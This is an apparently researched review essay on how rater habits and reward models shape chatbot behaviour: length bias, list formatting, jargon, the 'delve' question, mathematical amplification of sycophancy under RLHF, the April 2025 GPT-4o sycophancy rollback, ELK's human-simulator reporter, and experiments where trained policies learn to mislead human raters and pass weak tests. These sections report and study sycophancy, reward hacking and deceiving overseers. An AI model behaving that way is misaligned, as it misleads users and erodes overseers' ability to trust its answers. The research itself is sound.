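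Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation and concluded that the field is wrong to treat disagreement as a technical fault. They argue that statistical methods for finding one true label treat legitimate differences as errors, and that annotation should record the range of people's views instead. They also report that workers in insecure jobs give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. If so, some of the agreement in existing datasets comes from that pressure.

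A single label is easiest to justify when a question has a correct answer. A patient either has a disease or doesn't, so there is no benefit in preserving a misdiagnosis as a perspective. Passonneau and Carpenter used up to 25 crowd labels per item to identify which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. Dawid-Skene produced confident answers for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. The method also gives a probability for each label, so the results can still show uncertainty. Even contested questions can require a single decision, since a moderator must eventually leave a post up or take it down.

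Chew and colleagues suggest using the pattern of disagreement to help choose between a model with a single truth and one with a separate truth for each annotator. A single truth with some difficult items is reasonable if disagreement is concentrated on certain items, whoever labels them, but separate truths may fit better if it follows particular annotators, or pairs who regularly accept each other's reasoning. They applied this test to the VariErr data, in which four annotators judged one another's explanations. Differences between judges accounted for somewhat more variation than differences between items (1.16 against 0.94 on the model's scale), and certain pairs agreed unusually often, so they concluded that separate truths described the data better.

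They acknowledge, however, that a shared shortcut could produce the same pattern. Two annotators who both rely too much on word overlap will regularly accept each other's reasoning, and so would appear to share a perspective. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that mistaken labels are hard to tell from subjective ones. A model that accurately predicts each annotator's labels will therefore reproduce their bad habits as well as their values.

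Developers can at least postpone the decision by storing every annotator's labels, since they can calculate the majority later but can't recover individual labels from it. In the invented dialect example, A's labels are the only sign that something is wrong, and keeping them gives a reviewer a reason to look at the 100 disputed comments. If none of the annotators had known the dialect, all three might have labelled those comments "offensive", leaving no disagreement for a reviewer to notice.

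## Which habits of human feedback raters reach the reward model

A chatbot may write long, flattering answers full of lists because its raters liked such answers, or because the reward model gave high scores to features that raters didn't care about or even disliked. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both what people choose and what the reward model scores highly, preferably on the same answers.

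Ordinary preference pairs make a rater's habits hard to identify because the two answers differ in many ways at once. For example, longer answers usually contain more information, so a rater who often picks them may not care about length.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (touching on many points without being specific about any). GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, would probably appear in both.

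Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human choice. Paid participants in Britain and the United States judged all the pairs except those for vagueness, which the researchers judged because the task required knowledge of language-processing research.

Two measures describe the results:

skew = share of pairs in which the answer with more of the feature gets the higher score

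miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose different answers

Skew and miscalibration are both necessary measures. If a model and a group of people each choose the longer answer in half of the pairs, their skews are equal. But if they choose it in opposite halves, miscalibration is 100%.

The researchers tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters:

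| Added feature | People chose it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. On jargon, they followed human judgement no better than chance, since choosing jargon at random in 47.5% of pairs would have produced disagreement on about 49%.

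Some of the disagreement reflects uncertainty among the human judges. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three judges chose the same answer in only about one pair in six. When judges disagree this much, three other people might often have reached a different majority, and even a very good reward model would have appeared miscalibrated.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so on average people slightly avoided these features and the reward model favoured them. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's. That is true of the sizes of the correlations, but because the signs are opposite, the model's preference was not simply a stronger version of people's.

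### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in the same sample of 2,500 training comparisons that gave the 65.5% win rate for lists. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. People made very few of the choices in this sample, although the researchers describe them as human.

The data came from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward*. Its first version had 81,973 pairs:

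| Dataset | Pairs | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule that harmful requests deserve a refusal and harmless ones an answer |

Models therefore decided 83% of the pairs and people about 9%. Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as labelled by humans, but its labels only record whether a request is harmful and whether an answer refuses it. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the preference dataset with about 5,000 fewer Magpie pairs, which hardly changes the proportions. If their sample was representative, human ratings decided only about 230 of the 2,500 comparisons.

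The 65.5% figure therefore mostly measures ArmoRM's preference for lists. A language model wrote five answers to each Magpie question, and the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the winner and the loser. ArmoRM also often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters higher than answers from versions with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues considered this a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the smaller model's answers when choosing which pairs to keep.

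This doesn't affect the comparison on the rewritten answers, which people did judge, but it changes the explanation. A reward model can reproduce its training labels accurately and still disagree with people, because another model supplied the labels. Jargon may be an example. The answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time in the training sample and 47.5% with the reward models, but only 20.9% with people. The first figure is only roughly comparable with the other two, because the training answers were not rewritten to isolate jargon.

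### Copying, exaggerating and diverging

A reward model copies a habit if it favours a feature about as much as raters do, and exaggerates the habit if it favours the feature more than they do. It diverges from raters if it favours a feature they are indifferent to or dislike.

Lists are the clearest case of copying. People chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. This is better evidence of a human taste for lists than the training data provides, although it comes from short factual or practical questions, where a list is often suitable. (The paper's appendix gives the wrong instruction for removing structure, a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a misprint, but if GPT-4o really received it, the pairs did not isolate structure.)

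The reward models diverged from people on length, usually scoring the longer answer higher when people usually chose the shorter one. Jargon is harder to classify, because people clearly disliked it but the models had not learned to penalize it and scored answers nearly the same with or without it.

It is hard to show by counting choices that a reward model exaggerates raters' habits. If raters choose a list over an otherwise equal answer 65.5% of the time, a reward model that learns these odds exactly will still score the list higher in 100% of such pairs. A majority vote of three people also raises the share, but only to 72.5%.

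Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the models' outright choices with majority votes, which can make a model that only copies raters' habits appear to exaggerate them. A fairer test would use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each difference in score into a probability, then compare the average probability with the share of individual votes. The method of comparison is unlikely to explain the result for length, where people and models leaned in opposite directions.

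### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training examples that show what should happen if one feature changes, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. To discourage jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon, had GPT-4o add some to the losing answer, and kept that answer as the loser. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, so that the new data would not be too unusual.

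Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed.

Individual features differed widely from the averages. Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 pairs per feature, only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance.

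This pattern is to be expected, because the added pairs train the model to associate a feature with losing answers, whatever people think of it. That helps if the model weights the feature more heavily than people do. But the reward models already matched people's preference for lists and gave sycophancy less weight than people did, so training them against either feature could only move them away from people's preferences.

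The researchers also trained models on length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that reward models favour long answers. One of its three datasets was WebGPT, in which people compared detailed answers to open-ended questions. They preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.23 points under the Bradley-Terry formula.

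Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons and had it score groups of eight new answers to the same question. Within each group, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. If scores and lengths roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that the longer of two answers gets the higher score is

1/2 + arcsin(0.72) / π ≈ 76%

The reward model's choices thus followed length much more closely than the raters' had, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the model gave too much weight to length. If the model had learned to recognise only length, the correlation would be nearly 1 even if each extra word raised the score only slightly.

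Raters' preference for longer answers seems to explain much of what the reward model learned. The model agreed with 61.5% of the raters' choices, only about six points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. When the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, a new reward model learned almost nothing from the remaining data and agreed with only 52.6% of choices, hardly better than guessing.

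Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward model's confidence in individual training pairs, which stayed close to zero for most of them. The pairs on which the model became confident were largely those where the longer answer was labelled better, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length is an easy pattern to learn and recurs on every subject, whereas whether an answer about tax law is correct depends on details that few other examples share.

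The other two datasets contain no judgements by paid raters. In the first, upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange decided the winner. In the second, a language model wrote both answers under instructions designed to make one better, and that one counted as the winner. The longer answer won 59.6% of the time in the first dataset and 63.1% in the second, and the reward models' scores again correlated with length, at 0.55 and 0.67. Balancing the lengths of winners and losers in the second dataset reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can therefore come to prefer longer answers without learning this from raters, and a length imbalance in the data is not always the only cause.

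In the later experiment with rewritten answers, GPT-4o was told to make answers longer without changing anything else, and people chose the longer version only a third of the time, so raters do not simply like long answers. This result and the earlier finding could both be true. Raters may reward the extra information that long answers usually contain and dislike padding, while a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward length. Policies trained against such reward models also tend to write longer answers.

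### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that raters encourage flattery is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowd workers had chosen between an assistant's answers. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the worker's choice from all the features at once:

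P(A beats B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.24 points of reward.

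In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that endorsed a user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the most difficult misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

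These conditions were demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeable answers to each misconception and kept the one that a similar preference model scored highest. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a persuasive answer with a correction that gives no reasons. The crowd workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their mistakes show that well-written falsehoods can fool people, not that people like others to agree with them. The preference model's choices cannot be attributed to people alone, since its training data included both human and AI judgements.

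A much larger study narrows the conclusion about raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish agreement that a user deserves from agreement that the user doesn't. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, on a scale from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement, and judged whether the claim was valid. The table gives the difference between how often the winning answer was more agreeable and how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

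| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the two answers were most commonly equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, annotators preferred it about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

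Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often greatest where agreement is appropriate. This fits hh-rlhf, but in Chatbot Arena the largest difference they list among kinds of claim is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves. A person who has just described a quarrel with a friend has a stake in hearing that the friend was wrong, while a crowd worker judging someone else's quarrel doesn't. These differences also aren't adjusted for other qualities of the answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues did adjust for them in their analysis.

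Even appropriate agreement could mislead a reward model. If most users in the training data are right, raters will usually have good reason to prefer responses that endorse users' claims, but the model may learn to reward endorsement whether or not the claim is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training reward models on the three datasets.

In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges favoured flattery more than people did, but reward models did not. On the rewritten pairs used in the tests, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. Three commercial language models, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

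A judge's instructions can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that endorsed the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. A developer who uses such criteria in place of human raters could introduce a habit that no rater had. The researchers searched for values likely to have this effect, so their results don't show how often it happens by accident.

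### Confident tone

It is less clear that raters reward a confident tone. Assertiveness was one of the features Sharma and colleagues analysed, so any preference for it in hh-rlhf changed a response's chance of being preferred by no more than about 6 percentage points when the other features were equal. Their experiment with misconceptions shows that convincing answers can mislead crowd workers, but those answers also agreed with the user, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

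There is also evidence from model training that reward models do not always favour confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a newer Skywork reward model. The Llama model's expressed confidence stayed at its original level under ordinary training and rose only when they added a penalty for length. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model, and it provides no evidence about what raters prefer.

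### Familiar phrasing and the word "delve"

After ChatGPT appeared, "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific writing. In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in a *Guardian* newsletter that human feedback raters were responsible. AI companies hire many raters in Africa, and if "delve" is common in Nigerian business English, for example, raters there might have preferred answers that used it.

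Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. It was one of 21 words they identified that had become more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when writing abstracts. They looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no sign that any national variety used them unusually often.

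This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation. Most of the national samples contain about a million words, and "delve" occurs about once per million words in biomedical abstracts and on Wikipedia. Even if Nigerians used it three times as often, a sample of that size would contain only about three examples, too few to rule out chance.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. In half of the pairs, the abstract with the overused words had a form of "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time in those pairs, so if anything they disliked "delve". In the remaining pairs, they had no clear preference.

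Some participants may already have associated "delve" with ChatGPT, which raters would not have done before ChatGPT existed. The abstracts were also flawed, because ChatGPT had to include words that didn't always suit the subject. The results therefore don't rule out that earlier raters liked "delve". The study also had no participants in Africa, so it can't test the claim about African raters.

A second study by the same researchers, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided some of these problems. It compared two versions of Llama 3.2, one before and one after training on instructions and human preferences, by having them continue thousands of biomedical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, and the earlier one 0.6 times. The researchers scored each word based on how much more the later version used it.

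Llama then generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that contained any of the 21 words from their first study, including "delve". They selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more high-scoring words than the other. The 400 participants were from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa. The researchers excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices.

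Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a lead of about 0.1 points, less than half the lead implied by the 55.7% win rate for longer WebGPT answers. A simple test that treats the choices as independent puts the probability of such a result arising by chance below 1%.

But each participant judged up to 20 pairs, and the same 30 pairs recurred throughout, so the choices were not independent. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for this and report a highly significant result, but it only shows that the average differs from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. In their published figures, the average is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance would produce about one time in eight. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest.

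Participants' choices also varied with the words. They chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. This comparison was made after the fact, but the result resembles the dislike of "delve" in the first study.

The story about "delve" and African English has little direct support. The Indian participants disliked the word, the mostly African participants never saw it, and neither study included a comparison group from Britain or the United States. If the small preference for other favoured words is real, it need not come from dialect. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters might treat sophisticated vocabulary as a sign of quality, or that younger raters might prefer words that were already becoming fashionable.

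Neither study trained a reward model on its participants' choices. To test Hern's conjecture directly, researchers could have raters in Nigeria and Britain compare the same pairs of responses, train a separate reward model on each group's choices, and measure how much "delve" changes the scores from each model.

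## How training against a reward model enlarges a rater habit

A reward model that slightly favours a trait can produce a policy that shows the trait most of the time, because policy training pushes scores up rather than matching how often raters chose each kind of answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Their main case is agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait.

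### How a small preference grows

Policy training maximises the average reward minus (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base), the penalty for drifting from the base model. For a single prompt, the best possible policy is

π_β(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the formula to give the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) · [log(π_β(y) / π_base(y)) + log Z]

Putting this into the objective, for any policy π, leaves

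(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second term is zero when π equals π_β and lowers the total otherwise, so π_β is the best policy. Ideal training therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(β · r) and rescales the results.

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. The trained policy's share of agreeing answers is the base model's average of g · exp(β · r), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's own share gives

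share after − share before = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance over the base model's answers is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a lead of about 0.5 points. Suppose also that all agreeing answers get the same score, all correcting answers get the same lower score, and the base model agrees 30% of the time. Its odds of agreeing are 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by exp(0.5β):

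| β | Answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. A classifier trained on their choices would give agreement a probability of 62%, but a policy trained on the resulting reward can agree far more often than that. (The values of β mean little on their own, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.)

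The result also depends on the base model. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same reward at β = 4 would raise this to 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little agreement to amplify when the base model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks.

Scores normally vary within each group, so the difference in average score predicts the direction of change only while optimisation pressure is weak. As β grows, exp(β · r) gives more and more weight to the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, a brilliant one, scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so agreement increases at first. Once β exceeds about 0.3, the brilliant corrections carry enough weight to push agreement below its starting rate of 30%, and at β = 1 the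 policy agrees only 7% of the time. Rare, very persuasive agreeing answers would instead increase agreement.

The derivation also holds for habits unrelated to agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that training would amplify this shift too. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and report no measurements.

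### Why a preference in most pairs is not enough

To connect the reward to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. For each pair, they take the probability P that raters choose the agreeing answer and convert it into log-odds. The mixed-pair statistic is the average:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Weak optimisation will therefore increase agreement when B is positive.

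Counting how often raters prefer agreement can give a different result, because log-odds also reflect how lopsided each preference is. Suppose raters choose nine in ten agreeing answers over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth gives dangerous advice, and they choose it only 1% of the time. Raters then favour agreement in 90% of pairs and choose it 54% of the time overall, but

B = 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60 ≈ −0.09

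Agreeing answers have the lower average score, so weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common.

This exception offers little protection in practice. If all corrections score the same in this example, agreement never falls by as much as a tenth of a percentage point, and it rises again once β passes about 0.1. By β = 1 it has risen from 30% to 37%, because training has almost eliminated the dangerous answers and the remaining agreeing answers all score higher than the corrections. A developer who measured only the average gap would have wrongly predicted that agreement would fall.

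The statistic can also mislead if raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, for example because they prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues show that B still predicts the sign of the average gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's error. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points could cancel a B of up to 0.22. That is almost half the lead in the 62% example, so an error of this size matters when the raters' bias is modest.

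### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. Some prompts were factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

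On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but training on the others would still push a policy towards the user's mistake.

An instruction to support the user probably also makes answers warmer and less hedged. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or emotional tone, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for encouragement. Because the experiment started from finished reward models, it also can't show whether the preference came from raters or arose during reward-model training.

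They then tested whether the gap predicts what optimisation does. Instead of training a policy for each reward model, they used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. If U(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y, then

share after − share before = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

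Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank. In the simple example with a 30% base rate, it picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N answers agrees, which happens 76% of the time for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8. The result would be the same if agreeing answers led by 0.01 points instead of 0.5. In practice, the scores of agreeing and non-agreeing answers overlap, so a small average lead usually has a smaller effect.

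As predicted, a larger N led to more agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and to less on the other prompts. Some such pattern was almost inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap in average scores and picked the answers. The more informative result is that the gap, measured on one model's answers, carried over to the answers another model wrote for the best-of-N test. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but this compares only one pair of models.

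### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, they look for the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

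λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the base model's average of exp(β · r) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. In the first example, λ is 0.5, which removes the whole lead, so the policy agrees 30% of the time at every value of β. The penalty doesn't make the policy more truthful than the base model, which already accepted 30% of the false claims.

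Applying the penalty formula requires a detector that can identify, throughout training, whether an answer agrees with the user. Mild endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, because people often hint at their views and an answer can support them through what it leaves out. If the detector makes consistent mistakes, the policy can learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also needs to know when the user is wrong, because the formula applies only in those cases. Without this restriction, the penalty would discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right.

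Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than a cruder one.

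They also conjecture that the raters' bias arises when a rater shares the user's misconception and so prefers an answer that endorses it. This is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. If the conjecture is right, having other people rate the answers should make reward models less sycophantic. The strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts, fits this explanation. But that dataset differs from the others in many ways, and nobody has yet compared ratings by prompt writers with ratings by other people on the same prompts.

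### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of a case in which user feedback probably made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The version it released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

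The formula for the best policy shows how adding a signal could have this effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 points lower than corrections, while user feedback scores them 0.5 points higher. If the total reward is 80% primary signal and 20% feedback, agreement has a disadvantage of 0.14 points and training makes it less common. If the same two signals are weighted equally, agreement has an advantage of 0.10 points and training makes it more common.

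OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

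The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a trial that uses the same kind of ratings.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

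This is the best-known case of the mechanism in a deployed product, but the evidence for the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish results from versions trained with and without the feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from that signal rather than the others.

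### Learning the habit or predicting the rater

A policy that flatters its raters may have learned that flattering answers earn high scores, or it may have learned to predict what a rater would approve of and choose its answers accordingly. The two policies behave alike as long as the raters stay the same. If new raters dislike flattery, the first policy will keep flattering them until further training corrects it, while the second will stop once it has information about their tastes. The second policy could also exploit a weakness that never influenced the training labels, if it learned about that weakness elsewhere.

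*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training on human labels might produce a model that predicts people. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show if the system carries out a plan. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the videos and supply the correct answers for training.

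The developers hope for a direct translator, a reporter that puts what the predictor has computed into plain language. But they might get a human simulator, which outputs what a person watching the video would conclude. When people can see what happened, both give the same answers. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator's answer is that the real diamond is gone, while the human simulator's is that it is safe.

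When people mislabel a training video, the human simulator can reproduce their mistake, but the direct translator gives the true answer, which contradicts the label. Christiano and colleagues conclude that any human mistake would favour the simulator.

The human simulator has an advantage over the direct translator only when people's labelling mistakes are consistent enough to predict. Suppose people label 1,000 videos. They are fooled by all 20 in which someone has stuck a photograph over the camera lens, and they press the wrong key on 20 others at random. The direct translator's answers differ from all 40 wrong labels. The human simulator's answers match the labels on the 20 photograph videos, but it can't predict the random errors, so its answers differ from the other 20 wrong labels.

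Removing every mistake from the training labels would not solve the problem, because the two reporters would then fit them equally well. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring reporters that are simpler or need less computation, but simulating a person may be easier than translating the contents of a very complicated predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses favouring reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video.

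These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. The vault is also a thought experiment, and its reporter answers questions about facts, whereas a chatbot's policy is trained to earn a high score.

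### How training affects raters' accuracy

Experiments show that a policy can become better at getting human raters to accept wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with seven billion parameters, on two tasks where the researchers could check whether an answer was correct. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

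For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated a habit of their raters, who mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

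Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers from before and after training without telling them which was which. The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The raters earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
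|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training, so the rise in approval was mostly unearned. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair. In the first row, the raters did worse than random guessing.

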